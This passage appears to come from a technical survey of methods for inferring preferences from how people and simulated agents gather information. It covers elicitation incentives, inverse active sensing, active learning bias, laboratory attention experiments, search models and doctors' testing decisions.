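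Echenique and Prasad show that the experimenter can sometimes infer the truth from a strategic answer. If the chance of getting the sure amount falls by more than half with each further question, the traveller does best by stopping at $60. This is exactly one step too late, so the experimenter can correct the answer by subtracting a step. Their general theorem requires the chance to fall even faster, in this example to less than about a twentieth of its previous value each time. By the sixth question the chance would be below one in three million, and few people would bother to work out their best answer when the chance is so small.

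Halving the range of offers with each question saves questions but gives people more opportunity to gain by lying. Suppose the offers run from $10 to $70 and the lottery is worth $30 to someone. If he answers honestly, the experimenter offers $40, $20 and $30, and his three choices are worth $33 on average. If he pretends that the lottery is worth $50 to him, the offers are $40, $60 and $50, and his choices are worth $47 on average. Amin and colleagues, whose binary search worked so well, assumed that nobody would lie in this way.

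Echenique and Prasad's general solution is to carry out only the person's choice on the last question, and to design the questions so that lying can't improve the outcome. They count a method as incentive compatible if, after enough questions, no strategy gains more than a small amount τ over honest answers, except with a small probability ν. They give several conditions under which such a method is possible.

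- **A matching outcome for every type of person.** Each possible set of preferences has its own outcome, and everyone prefers the outcomes that belong to preferences closer to their own. If people differ only in how much noise they like, for example, the outcome for each person could be a hotel with exactly that much noise. The observer compares two hotels, keeps the winner, compares it with the next one, and finally gives the person the last winner. Lying could only eliminate a hotel that the person likes better.
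- **Smooth preferences that differ everywhere.** The outcomes are lists of amounts, such as quantities of several goods. Preferences are continuous and strictly convex, which roughly means that people like mixtures better than extremes, and no two types of person would trade one good for another at the same rates at the same outcome. Each type then has a different favourite among a suitable set of outcomes, and the same search works.
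- **Beliefs instead of tastes.** If the observer wants to know how likely someone thinks each of n events is, and the person cares only about average winnings, a faster method exists. The number of questions grows a little faster than n^1.5, and the person can gain at most a very small amount by lying.

The first two methods are slow because they go through every type of person one at a time. With five features and ten levels of each, they need about 100,000 comparisons. Echenique and Prasad don't know how to do much better without further assumptions about preferences.

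Their guarantees also cover only what the person receives at the end of the experiment. Suppose the traveller admits that a refund is worth $120 to her, and the airline then charges her $120 for it instead of $80 on each of her next ten trips. Her honesty costs her $400, so she has reason to lie unless the last question is worth more than that to her.

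## Simulated agents whose preferences are known

Researchers cannot directly check an inference about how much a real traveller minds losing a fare, because they don't know her true preferences. In a simulation, they set an artificial agent's preferences, let it ask questions and act, and give the observer only the resulting record. They can then measure the error by comparing the observer's estimate with the preferences they set.

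Success in a simulation shows less than failure does, because the same researchers often write both the agent and the method, using the same equations for each. Success then shows that an observer can infer preferences by working backwards through those equations with a certain amount of data, but not that people follow them. Simulations are more useful when the agent departs from the method's assumptions in a known way, because researchers can then see how much the departure worsens the method's inferences.

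### Testing against a deadline

Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, model an agent that chooses among several tests, decides when to stop testing and then commits to a decision. A deadline may end the process at any step. Their main examples are doctors, who may have to stop testing because the patient develops a complication. The doctor asks, acts and has the preferences, so this is arrangement A.

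The loss from one episode has three parts:

- η_a(θ), if the agent makes the wrong decision before the deadline when the true state is θ;
- η_b(θ), if the deadline arrives first;
- η_c(λ) × c(λ) for each test λ that the agent runs, where c(λ) is a fixed cost, such as the price of the test.

The weights η are the preferences the observer wants to infer. For the traveller, they would represent how much she minds buying the wrong ticket, finding the flight sold out, and making a phone call or writing an email.

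The risk of reaching the deadline can depend on both the test and the true state, which means that an agent learns something just from still having time. If p(θ,λ) is the chance that the deadline arrives during test λ, and q(ω | θ,λ) is the chance of result ω, the agent's updated belief μ′ satisfies

μ′(θ) ∝ (1 − p(θ,λ)) q(ω | θ,λ) μ(θ)

Suppose the traveller thinks her meeting is equally likely to be on or off, and emails the client to ask. During the day she waits, the flight has a 30 percent chance of selling out if the meeting is on, because other guests are booking too, and a 10 percent chance if it is off. She gets only an automatic out-of-office reply, but the flight is still available. Its availability raises the probability that the meeting is off from 50 to 56 percent.

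At each step the agent compares the expected loss from its best test with the expected loss from its best decision. If it stops and decides on θ̂, its expected loss is Σ η_a(θ) μ(θ), summed over the states other than θ̂. Jarrett and van der Schaar prove that the beliefs at which an optimal agent stops form a separate convex region for each decision, and that each region includes the belief that the decision is right with probability 1. The agent continues testing at any other belief. With two states and one test, the beliefs at which it continues form an interval, like the traveller's asking region.

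When the agent continues, its best test balances the information it expects before the deadline against the test's cost and the risk of running out of time. Its behaviour therefore reflects the weights. A simulated agent choosing among three hypotheses committed most readily to the one that was worst to miss. In another simulation, with four diseases, lowering the weight on testing costs let the doctor double-check results before moving on to more specific tests.

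### Working backwards to the weights

Jarrett and van der Schaar add noise with the Boltzmann model, applied to the expected total loss from each test or decision. The observer then calculates the probability of each combination of weights and β, given the recorded episodes:

P(η, β | record) ∝ P(η) P(β) Π P(choice | μ, η, β)

The product runs over every test and decision in every episode. The probabilities of the test results and of reaching the deadline don't depend on the doctor's preferences, so they cancel. The probability of an observer's choice of questions cancels in the same way when that choice depends only on the record.

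No simple formula gives this distribution, so a computer draws samples from it. It starts at a random point on a grid of possible weights and values of β, and works out how an agent with those preferences would behave. It then picks a neighbouring point at random. If that point is more probable given the record, the computer moves there, and if it is half as probable, the computer moves there half the time. After many steps, the share of time spent at each point approximates its probability. In their examples, Jarrett and van der Schaar discard the first 300 samples and keep 1,000. The computer must solve the agent's whole decision problem again for every new set of weights, a computation that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's inequalities avoid.

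Jarrett and van der Schaar first tested the method on a simulated doctor who must decide whether a patient has a condition that would complicate surgery. Missing the condition has a weight of 0.75, and wrongly reporting it has a weight of 0.25. If she couldn't run another medical test, she would do best to report the condition whenever its probability was above 25 percent. They simulated 300 episodes with β = 10, which makes her fairly consistent. If she had to decide when the probability was 50 percent, she would make the better decision 92 percent of the time. The posterior probability was highest at the true weights.

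This is a good check that the method works on an agent that fits its assumptions, and the reported results were similar when β was ten times larger or smaller. But the check used only one pair of weights, so it doesn't show how large the error would typically be for other doctors.

The second experiment compares one hospital with the rest of its network. Two tests are available for the same disease, and the hospital secretly favours one. The model represents this bias as a lower weight on that test's cost. The observer correctly inferred a bias at the hospital from 300 episodes there, and almost none in the wider population from 1,000 episodes elsewhere. With real hospitals, the observer would also have to rule out ordinary reasons for the difference, such as a machine that works better at one site.

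In the third test, the agent violates the observer's assumptions. It looks only one step ahead, comparing a decision now with a decision after one more diagnostic test, and it requires more certainty to declare disease 2 than disease 1. The observer still fits its behavior as if it planned optimally. The fitted weights imply that the agent minds missing disease 1 more than missing disease 2.

Jarrett and van der Schaar don't regard this as a mistake, because they want to describe what the agent is *effectively* prioritising, so that an outsider can compare different decision makers on one scale. They add that the mismatch can't be too large, since an agent that acted at random would produce meaningless weights.

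The result should, though, make an observer cautious about inferring what the agent actually cares about. Suppose the traveller thinks a cancellation is 80 percent likely and can reach only the client's assistants, who are each right 90 percent of the time, independently of each other. As before, one call can't change her purchase, but two can if both assistants say that the meeting is on. If a call costs 0.4, a traveller who plans ahead should start phoning, but one who looks only one step ahead won't. An observer who knows that L2 is 20 and assumes she plans optimally will mistake her short planning horizon for a weaker dislike of overpaying, concluding from her silence that L1 is at most 4.1 when it is really 5.

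### What the observer already knows

The simulated observer knows the agent's prior belief in each episode, how reliable each test is, how likely each test is to run into the deadline, the fixed cost of each test and the result of every test the agent ran. It also assumes that test results are independent given the true state, and that the agent's beliefs follow the update rule exactly. Jarrett and van der Schaar say that real decision makers probably don't update this way, and that the rule is only a compact description of their behaviour.

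Deadlines can also distort the estimates, as wrong beliefs and unreliable answers did in the earlier examples. Suppose the traveller's call costs 1, but there is a 20 percent chance that the flight will sell out while she is on the phone, which would cost her 10. Phoning then costs her 3 on average, so she phones only when the probability of cancellation is between 0.15 and 0.4. An observer who doesn't know about the deadline will infer losses of 6.7 and 1.7 instead of 20 and 5, and will think she doesn't care much about mistakes when she is actually in a hurry.

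The prior beliefs must also vary. Jarrett and van der Schaar warn that if every episode started from the same belief, the data might not vary enough to estimate the weights. The simulations drew prior beliefs at random from all possible values, which favors the method because it produces cases near every edge.

Even with all this information, the overall scale of the weights remains unknown, because scaling them all up and β down by the same factor leaves behaviour unchanged, as in any Boltzmann model. Jarrett and van der Schaar therefore lose nothing by restricting all weights to between 0 and 1. Their grid has steps of 0.05, so it can represent one non-zero weight as at most 20 times another. It couldn't represent a traveller who minded losing a fare 200 times as much as a call. They recommend a finer grid if the estimates end up at opposite ends of the range.

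They describe their approach as embracing non-identifiability, because it returns a range of plausible preferences instead of one answer. The tests for stopping problems also return a set, but they don't require knowing how reliable the agent's sources are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which covers both hypothesis testing and search, also calls the inverse problem ill-posed. Inverse active sensing returns a distribution, which is more detailed than a set, but much of that detail comes from the method's stronger assumptions.

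### Good questions for the wrong model

The doctor chose her own tests, but in arrangement C the observer chooses the questions. A standard method is Bayesian adaptive design, in which the observer picks at each step the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about the unknown quantities in its model. This is efficient if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the observer can end up with worse predictions than if it had asked random questions. This problem is known as active learning bias.

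Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested this on simulated people who decide whether to accept gambles. Each gamble offers a gain G with probability p and otherwise a loss of size L, and the alternative is to receive nothing. The observer assumes a simple version of expected utility theory, in which the gamble's value is

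V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

and the person accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−V)). The only unknown is α, which controls how quickly larger amounts stop mattering. The observer asks 100 questions from a list of 200 gambles, and its score depends on how well it then predicts the answers to all 200. Sloman and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for adaptive questions and for questions chosen at random.

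When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, adaptive and random questions both led to nearly the best possible predictions, and adaptive questions got there faster. Sloman and colleagues then simulated people who followed prospect theory, a psychological theory that describes such choices better. These people gave losses up to twice as much weight as equal gains and treated probabilities as different from their stated values. The observer still assumed expected utility, and adaptive questions now led to systematically worse predictions than random ones.

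An example with two gambles shows why. Suppose a traveller values money in proportion to its amount but counts every loss double. Gamble A is a coin flip that wins $20 or loses $10. It is worth 0 to her, so she accepts it half the time. Gamble B wins $100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses $10. It is worth 4 to her, so she accepts it 98 percent of the time.

No single value of α explains her answers about both gambles. Her answers about A suggest an α of about 0, and those about B suggest 0.84. Under the observer's model, the predicted answer to B changes more with α, so B looks like the more informative question. If the observer asks only about B, it will predict that she accepts A 94 percent of the time. If it asks about both equally often, it will settle on an α of about 0.74 and predict 86 percent for A. The prediction for A is still badly wrong, but the predictions for the two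 gambles together are better.

The observer's model of the answers is wrong, so its estimate is a compromise, and the mix of questions determines which answers that compromise fits. Random questions at least produce a compromise suited to the whole list. The observer can't fix the problem by modelling how the questions were chosen, because that choice still cancels from the likelihood.

Sloman and colleagues had expected a second mechanism, that a wrong model would also lead to worse questions. They separated this from the effect of unrepresentative questions by fitting a line to data from a curve, a simpler problem in which the best questions don't depend on the answers. The bias still grew with the error in the model, so unrepresentative questions were enough to cause it. There was no bias when they fitted a quadratic or a cubic curve to quadratic data. An observer who isn't sure whether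 people dislike losses more than they like gains is therefore safer including loss aversion in the model, although each additional unknown takes more questions to estimate.

They also found that the bias shrinks if the observer assumes people's answers are noisier than they are. In the curve-fitting problem, almost all of this benefit came from less confident predictions, not from different questions. But the observer then learns less from each answer. They also suggest testing the model before relying on it and mixing in some exploratory questions.

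### Preferences that change or don't fit

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines a wider range of errors. It considers questions such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on features such as years on the waiting list or number of dependents. The simulated people score each option with a weighted sum of its features, using weights drawn at random from between −1 and 1, and choose the option with the higher score. The observer asks between 5 and 50 such questions, fits a linear model, and predicts the answers to 1,000 new ones.

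Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two adaptive methods. The boundary method selects the pair whose options are most nearly equal under the current model. The Bayesian method selects the question expected to provide the most information. Both adaptive methods outperformed random questions when the simulated people had stable, linear preferences and answered without noise. The researchers then changed one assumption at a time, averaging over 50 simulated people in each case.

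| How the simulated person departs from the model | Adaptive questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Preferences change after 10 answers, 5 features | The Bayesian method recovers and does better, in some cases within 10 more questions |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 answers, 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Follows if-then rules instead of adding up features | No better or worse with few features; the Bayesian method is slightly better with many |
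| The weight on one feature depends on another | Better if there are few such interactions; the advantage fades as they increase |
| Uses features the observer can't see | The advantage fades as more features are missing |
| Random error added to the difference in scores | The Bayesian method stays better; the boundary method does so only if the error is small |
| The weights themselves vary from answer to answer | About the same unless the variation is small |

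The effect of a change in preferences depends on its size. If people went from using every feature to using only their four most important ones, adaptive questions kept their advantage. If they switched to completely new weights, or began to rely on one feature alone, a late change could remove that advantage. After 30 answers, an adaptive method chooses questions to settle remaining doubts about the old preferences, and these may be poor questions about the new ones. Random questions don't have this problem, though the old answers still distort the fitted model. Both adaptive methods would eventually recover, but people choose them because they can't ask many questions.

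Keswani and colleagues conclude that the source of the noise matters. Their comparison supports this less clearly than it seems to, because the same noise setting produces different amounts of noise in the two models. If feature values are spread evenly from 1 to 10, a setting of 1 in the first model adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference in scores. In the second, it shifts the weights enough to change that difference by about 4. This calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests that part of the contrast comes from the amount of noise. An observer should worry about large variation in the answers, whatever causes it.

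These simulations also leave out much of what makes moral questions hard. The simulated people decide by either weighted sums or simple rules, and only one thing goes wrong at a time. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call for studies with real people. An observer that knows which problem to expect can give less weight to early answers or allow features to interact, but Keswani and colleagues don't test these remedies.

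### Choosing questions when the model may be wrong

Later work has tried to build robustness into the choice of questions. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, start by dividing the prediction error into parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best prediction the model could make if fitted to the whole range of questions, and f̂ the prediction it actually makes. Then

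(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first term is the error of the best available model, which no choice of questions can reduce. The second comes from limited or unrepresentative data. The third depends on whether these two errors point in the same direction.

For gamble A, the truth was 0.5, the best compromise for an even mix of the two gambles predicted 0.86, and an observer who asked only about B predicted 0.94. The three terms of the observer's squared error are 0.130, 0.006 and 0.058, so the last is much larger than the second. A prediction of 0.78 would be just as far from the best compromise, but its error would partly cancel the model's error, and the squared error would be 0.078 instead of 0.194.

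Tang and colleagues therefore propose two new rules for choosing questions. The first favours informative questions that also keep the whole set of questions similar to the cases the observer must predict. The second adds a preference for questions that should make the two errors offset each other. The observer can't calculate this directly because it has no access to the truth, so it trains a second model to fit the same data while making different predictions from the first, and favours questions on which the two models' predictions differ.

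In three simulated tasks where the model was wrong, the second rule gave the best predictions. In two of them it also chose the *least* representative questions. This changes the earlier explanation of active learning bias, because an unrepresentative set of questions can do harm but can also help if it pulls the estimate in the right direction. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) instead treats the choice of experiment as a max–min problem, in which the experimenter looks for the design with the best worst case.

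It is too early to rely on the new rules for inferring preferences. Tang and colleagues tested them on fitting a curve, locating the source of a signal and measuring how a drug moves through the body, and none of these tasks involved a person making choices. The rules also have settings that someone must tune, and changing one to make the questions more representative can affect how informative they are. Tang and colleagues leave open how to choose these settings automatically, which an observer of real people would need to do without knowing the right answer.

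## Experiments with people and records of their choices

Simulated people make only the mistakes that researchers program into them. Laboratory experiments use real people, but the experimenter sets the payoffs, as in a simulation, so an observer can infer the payoffs from behaviour and then check the answer.

### Counting balls for money

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018), students saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose between acts whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They had no time limit and paid nothing to look, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time. A few did, but most accepted some mistakes to save effort, and that effort is the cost of information here. Where the size of the reward mattered, the students earned points that raised their chance of winning a fixed prize, because under expected utility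 theory each point is worth the same, which isn't true of each extra dollar.

In one experiment, 52 people saw a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls, each equally likely, and chose between two acts. The right act earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize, and each person saw each reward 50 times. Caplin and Dean's two conditions here require that people make sensible use of what they saw, and that accuracy doesn't fall as the reward rises. Among the participants, 81 percent showed no statistically significant violation of either condition, 17 percent violated only the second and 2 percent only the first.

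This test is easy to pass, as Dean and Neligh acknowledge. Ambiguous data count in a person's favor, and someone who guesses at every reward level satisfies both conditions. When Dean and Neligh compared models person by person, a model in which people gather no information best described 29 percent of these people.

We also calculated what an observer who did not know the payoffs would have inferred, which is not in the paper. At the 5-point reward, people chose the first act 74 percent of the time when it was right and 40 percent of the time when it was wrong. The first condition then implies that being right about the second act is worth between 0.43 and 1.85 times as much as being right about the first. At the 95-point reward, the range is 0.31 to 2.8. Both ranges are wide, but they contain the true ratio, which is 1.

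The observer would do much worse at estimating the size of the rewards. Average accuracy rose only from 67 percent for a 5-point reward to 75 percent for a 95-point reward. If information costs are proportional to Shannon information, the log-odds of a right choice in this task are proportional to the reward. The log-odds rose from 0.71 to 1.10, so an observer who made this assumption and knew that the smaller reward was 5 points would estimate the larger one at about 8 points instead of 95.

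Part of this could come from averaging over people with different costs, which makes the response to rewards look flatter than it is for any one person. So Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon model predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly more. The published version (Dean and Neligh, 2023) also concludes that people adjust their attention to incentives, but not in the way that costs linear in Shannon entropy imply.

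The data fit much better if the Shannon cost is raised to a power of about 4.2, so that learning twice as much takes 19 times as much effort. A cost based on a more general measure of entropy fits equally well. But Dean and Neligh could estimate that power only because they knew the rewards. Someone trying to infer the rewards from real choices would have to take the power from an experiment like this one and assume that it applies to phoning a client as well as to counting balls.

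### What else makes people look

A new option can change what people choose by giving them a reason to gather information. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, 28 people could take 50 points for certain or choose an act that paid slightly less in the first of two states and slightly more in the second, for example 40 and 55. Finding out the state was hardly worth the effort. Dean and Neligh then added a third act that paid 100 points in the first state and nothing in the second. This made it worth finding out the state, and people who learned it was the second did best with the act that paid 55. The share choosing that act in the second state rose from 28 to 56 percent.

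Under the Boltzmann model, or any model in which randomness comes only from people's changing tastes, adding an option can never make an existing one more popular. An observer using such a model would have to conclude that people had come to like the 55-point act more. Similarly, an airline that introduces a very cheap nonrefundable fare might sell more refundable ones, because travellers phone their clients first in the hope of saving money, and some learn that the meeting is off.

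How much information people gather also depends on what they expect to learn later. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* reports an experiment in which the promise of free information in the future led people to gather more now if they started out leaning towards one state, and less if they thought both states equally likely. The first result makes sense if one piece of information is too weak to change a confident person's decision but two together might, as with the calls to the client's two assistants. An observer who didn't know about the promise would misjudge how much was at stake for both groups.

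Dean and Neligh also tested something close to the edges of the asking region. They first estimated how sure each of 54 people was when choosing an act at even odds. Under the Shannon model, if someone typically stops looking when 70 percent sure, and the experimenter tells her that the odds are already 75 percent, she should choose the more likely act without looking. Only about 30 percent of the people who should have done this always chose the more likely act. Among people who should have kept looking, the share was lower, between 0 and 13 percent, so the prediction is right about the direction, but the edge is much less sharp than the model predicts. One reason may be that some screens were easier to read than others, so a glance was worthwhile even for someone who was fairly sure.

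People can also appear indifferent to a choice because it is difficult. In the last experiment, 23 people judged whether a screen had more than 50 red balls, and a right answer always earned $10. The Shannon model predicts equal accuracy for 51 balls and 60, because the payoffs are the same, but accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each ball further from the boundary. An observer who treated accuracy as a measure of the stakes would conclude that people cared more about the easy screens. Models in which neighbouring numbers are harder to tell apart than distant ones best described 73 percent of the participants.

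### Inferring wants from a detour

People often infer what someone wants from how that person looks for information. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied this with short animations of a student choosing lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. In the main example, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

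Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appeared.

The reasoning is the same as for the traveller's phone call. Going back shows that he prefers Korean to Lebanese, so only the hope of Mexican food can explain the walk. If the effort of the walk lowered his utility by 1 and he gave the Mexican truck a probability of q, then q times the extra utility of Mexican over Korean food must be at least 1. That extra utility must be at least 2 if q = 0.5, and at least 10 if q = 0.1. How much he must want Mexican food depends on how likely he thought he was to find it, so a viewer has to infer his wants and beliefs together.

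Baker and colleagues' model uses a student's path to calculate a probability for every combination of initial beliefs and preferences he might have. It treats his walk as a Markov decision process in which he sees only what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and loses a small amount of reward with every step. He chooses his steps by the Boltzmann formula. Baker and colleagues compared the estimates of this model and three rival models with 16 people's ratings for 73 animations.

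| Model | What it assumes | Correlation with ratings of wants | Correlation with ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | The student has uncertain beliefs and walking is costly | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| True belief | He already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| No cost | Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues | Viewers associate movement towards a truck with wanting it | 0.62 | 0.77 |

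The second model corresponds to ordinary IRL. A student who knew what was behind the building would never walk there and back, so this model can explain the detour only as noise. Leaving out beliefs also made its estimates of what he wanted worse. The motion-cue model matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, but it had ten weights fitted to those ratings, and its estimates of what he wanted were the worst of all the models.

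The ratings also depended on what the student found at the far spot. When it was empty and he turned back, viewers could not tell whether he had hoped for Mexican or Lebanese food.

A second experiment reversed the problem. 176 people knew the student's order of preference among three food carts but couldn't see where the carts were, and some carts might be closed. They had to work out the locations from his path alone. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the rival models. So people who know what someone wants can use his search as evidence about the world.

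These correlations measure how closely the model matches people's judgements, not how often the judgements are right. The student was an animated triangle with no real food preferences. Baker and colleagues also left out five animations that didn't fit a rational student. They accept that people may assume others act rationally even when this isn't true, in which case viewers and the model would make the same mistake.

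### Accepting a plan after answering questions

In Baker and colleagues' animations, the observer only watches, but an assistant's questions can affect what the principal does next, which observers often treat as evidence. *Is That Clear?* tested this with 180 people, each given three of six planning tasks. One of the six was the New York trip with the choice of hotels.

Each task had three parts, such as the hotel, lunch and the afternoon. Each part combined a fixed requirement, such as a maximum price, with a preference between two options that the task left open. Half the people received a plan immediately. The other half first answered questions about their preferences on two of the three parts, and their plans followed those answers. The researchers picked one of the two options at random for the third part, and for all three parts when people answered no questions.

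Each person had three plans, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. No plan went against a preference the person had stated. For example, one plan for a new door lock respected a person's wish to install it himself, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive and he needed it within one.

| Plan | Accepted unchanged without questions | Accepted unchanged after questions |
|---|---|---|
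| Meets every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Breaks a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Breaks one in a part the assistant asked about | – | 60% |
| Breaks one in the part it didn't ask about | – | 43% |

People who had answered questions also spent less time reading, 55 seconds on average instead of 81. They felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, though they didn't report trusting the assistant more. They named the error 23 percent of the time when it was in the part the assistant had asked about, and 37 percent of the time when it was in the other part.

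Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence after a question. Suppose a plan is equally likely to meet every requirement or to break one. By the figures in the table, acceptance without questions raises the probability that the plan meets them all from 50 to 61 percent. If the possible error is in a part that the assistant asked about, acceptance raises it only to 56 percent. Suppose the traveller needs a room for under $360, says that she prefers quiet, and then accepts a quiet room at $400. An observer might conclude that quiet is worth more to her than staying within her budget, but she may not have checked the price.

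The study doesn't show that being asked changes what people want. It didn't measure anyone's preferences both before and after the questions, and people who received a plan immediately never stated theirs. That group asked for a different option because of taste in 19 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for people who were asked first. But their plans were based on random choices, so we would expect this difference even if preferences hadn't changed.

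The difference between the two kinds of error also has two possible explanations. People may have felt that a topic they had discussed was settled, or they may have liked those parts of the plan more because they matched their answers. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. A third group could help to do so if its members received plans that matched their known preferences without being asked anything. The tasks were also hypothetical, and someone who will really be locked out of her flat may read the delivery date more carefully.

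### What shoppers open and what they buy

Records of real choices involve real stakes, but the observer doesn't know the payoffs, as they would in an experiment. Online shops record some of the search, such as which products people opened and in what order, as well as what they bought.

Liu (2021), in *Sequential Search Models*, describes the standard way to infer tastes from such records. A shopper sees a list of hotels and has a rough idea of what each is worth to her. Opening a hotel's page takes effort and reveals how well the hotel really suits her, which is called its match value. For each unopened hotel there is a reservation value r, defined by

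c = E[max(u − r, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the page and u is what the hotel will turn out to be worth. If the best hotel she has found so far is worth exactly r to her, opening this one is worth just what it costs.

Suppose one hotel is equally likely to be worth $80 or $120 to her, and opening its page takes effort she values at $5. Its reservation value is $110, because if she already had a hotel worth that much, opening the page would give her a one in two chance of gaining $10, which just makes up for the effort. A second hotel, whose page takes the same effort to open, is equally likely to be worth $55 or $135, so its reservation value is $125. She should open the second page first, although she expects that hotel to be worth $5 less on average.

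The optimal strategy is to open pages in descending order of reservation value, stop when the best hotel found is worth more than any unopened hotel's reservation value, and book it. The observer can infer an inequality from each step.

| What the shopper does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Opens A before B | A has the higher reservation value |
| Opens another page | The best hotel so far is worth less than that page's reservation value |
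| Stops | The best hotel so far is worth more than every unopened hotel's reservation value |
| Buys A | A is worth the most of the hotels she opened |

Researchers usually turn these inequalities into probabilities and find the tastes and search costs that make the record most likely.

To do this, they have to assume how much match values vary. If every hotel could be $20 better or worse than its average value and opening a page costs $5, each reservation value is $10 above that average. If every hotel could be $40 better or worse and opening a page costs $15, the reservation values are the same, so the shopper opens the pages in the same order. Liu cites a proof by Yavorsky and colleagues (2021) that if match values follow a normal distribution, researchers can't separate the variance of match values from the search cost unless something changes the search cost but not the products' value.

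Most studies assume a normal distribution and typically set its variance to 1. Fixing one variance can be harmless, because it only sets the scale. But if the model also includes tastes that the searcher has before searching and the researcher can't see, fixing both variances also fixes their ratio. That ratio measures how much of what matters to her she learns by searching, so fixing it is a substantive assumption about her.

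A hotel's position in the list can supply the missing variation, since people have to scroll further to reach hotels lower down. But a website usually puts good hotels at the top, so an observer may think people chose a hotel for its convenient position when they chose it for its quality. Liu uses data from the travel website Expedia, which showed some users hotels in random order and others in its usual order.

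Liu's own method uses only which of two hotels each person opened first. A hidden quality that everyone values equally, such as a pleasant lobby, is the same for all the people who saw the same pair, so differences in which hotel they opened first must come from things that varied from person to person, such as the price or the position. The method works without purchase data or a full list of opened pages, and it allows for many possible distributions of match values.

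Liu estimates the effect of position at between $0.11 and $0.36. The usual method overstates it by at least $1.17 when it ignores that better hotels appear higher up. Even with randomly ordered lists, assuming a normal distribution with a variance of 1 overstates it by at least $2.99, over eight times Liu's highest estimate. These figures come from a preliminary draft and measure the error against Liu's own estimates, since nobody knows the true effect. If they are roughly right, the assumption about variance caused a larger error than ignoring the website's ranking.

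Many records contain only the purchase, so the observer doesn't know which options the shopper rejected and which she never saw. Dean and Caplin (2011) point out in *Search, Choice and Revealed Preference* that someone who hasn't seen every option may choose a worse one only because she didn't know about the better one. They propose recording people's provisional choices during the search. If a shopper switches from hotel A to hotel B after opening B's page, she has seen both, so the switch is evidence that she prefers B. In *Search and Satisficing*, a related experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), most people searched one option at a time and stopped when they found one that was good enough.

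### Doctors who differ in skill

Preferences are also hard to infer from medical records, because a doctor who orders more tests than another may be more worried about missing a disease or less able to tell which patients have it.

A constructed example shows how easily an observer can confuse skill with preferences. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients with chest pain have a blood clot. A scan always finds it, and doctors treat a patient only if the scan finds one. A missed clot is 20 times as bad as a scan, so a doctor should order a scan whenever she puts the probability of a clot above 5 percent. A skilled doctor can separate 200 patients with a 40 percent risk from 800 with a 2.5 percent risk, and she scans only the 200. An unskilled doctor can't tell the patients apart, so she puts everyone's risk at 10 percent and scans all 1,000.

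The two doctors have the same preferences. But an observer who assumes that the unskilled doctor also recognised the low-risk patients will conclude that she scans patients with a 2.5 percent risk, and so regards a missed clot as at least 40 times as bad as a scan. If both doctors regarded a missed clot as only 8 times as bad as a scan, they would scan only patients whose risk seemed to be above 12.5 percent. The skilled doctor would still scan 200 patients and the unskilled one would scan nobody, so the same lack of skill would make her look careless.

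Sending similar patients to both doctors helps, as the nearly random assignment of judges did for Rambachan, but it isn't enough to tell skill from preference. A skilled doctor who is terrified of missing a clot would also scan everyone, so her record would look the same as the unskilled doctor's.

As with the hotels, the observer needs something that makes tests harder or easier to get. Suppose that on some busy days the scanner has room for only 200 of every 1,000 patients. The skilled doctor gives the places to her high-risk group and finds 80 clots, however anxious she is. The unskilled doctor has to choose at random and finds about 20. The observer can learn each doctor's skill from these days and then use it to infer her preferences from the quiet days. The unskilled doctor scans patients who all seem to her to have a 10 percent risk, so the observer can correctly conclude that she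 regards a missed clot as at least 10 times as bad as a scan, a weaker conclusion than the false one of 40 times.

Researchers can also vary the cost deliberately. Dean, Sautmann and Brown did this in *Subsidies, Information, and the Timing of Children's Health Care in Mali*, a randomised trial with 1,768 children. Some families received subsidised care, and some received visits from health workers. The researchers recorded symptoms and doctor visits every day for nine weeks, so they knew when each child needed care by World Health Organization standards.

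Without help, the probability that a child got needed care was below 5 percent. Cost was a large part of the reason, since subsidies raised the use of care by more than 250 percent. An observer who saw only the low rate without help might conclude instead that the parents weren't very worried. Parents were also more than five times as likely to seek care when a child needed it as when the child didn't, which suggests that they could often tell when care was needed. The health workers' visits had little overall effect on the use of care. The trial doesn't isolate the value of a diagnosis, because a visit to the doctor can also provide treatment.

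### What the doctor saw and the record lacks

Even a detailed medical record leaves things out. A doctor may order a scan because a patient looks grey and short of breath, but not write that down. Like the traveller's unrecorded phone calls, the missing information can make good judgement look like noise.

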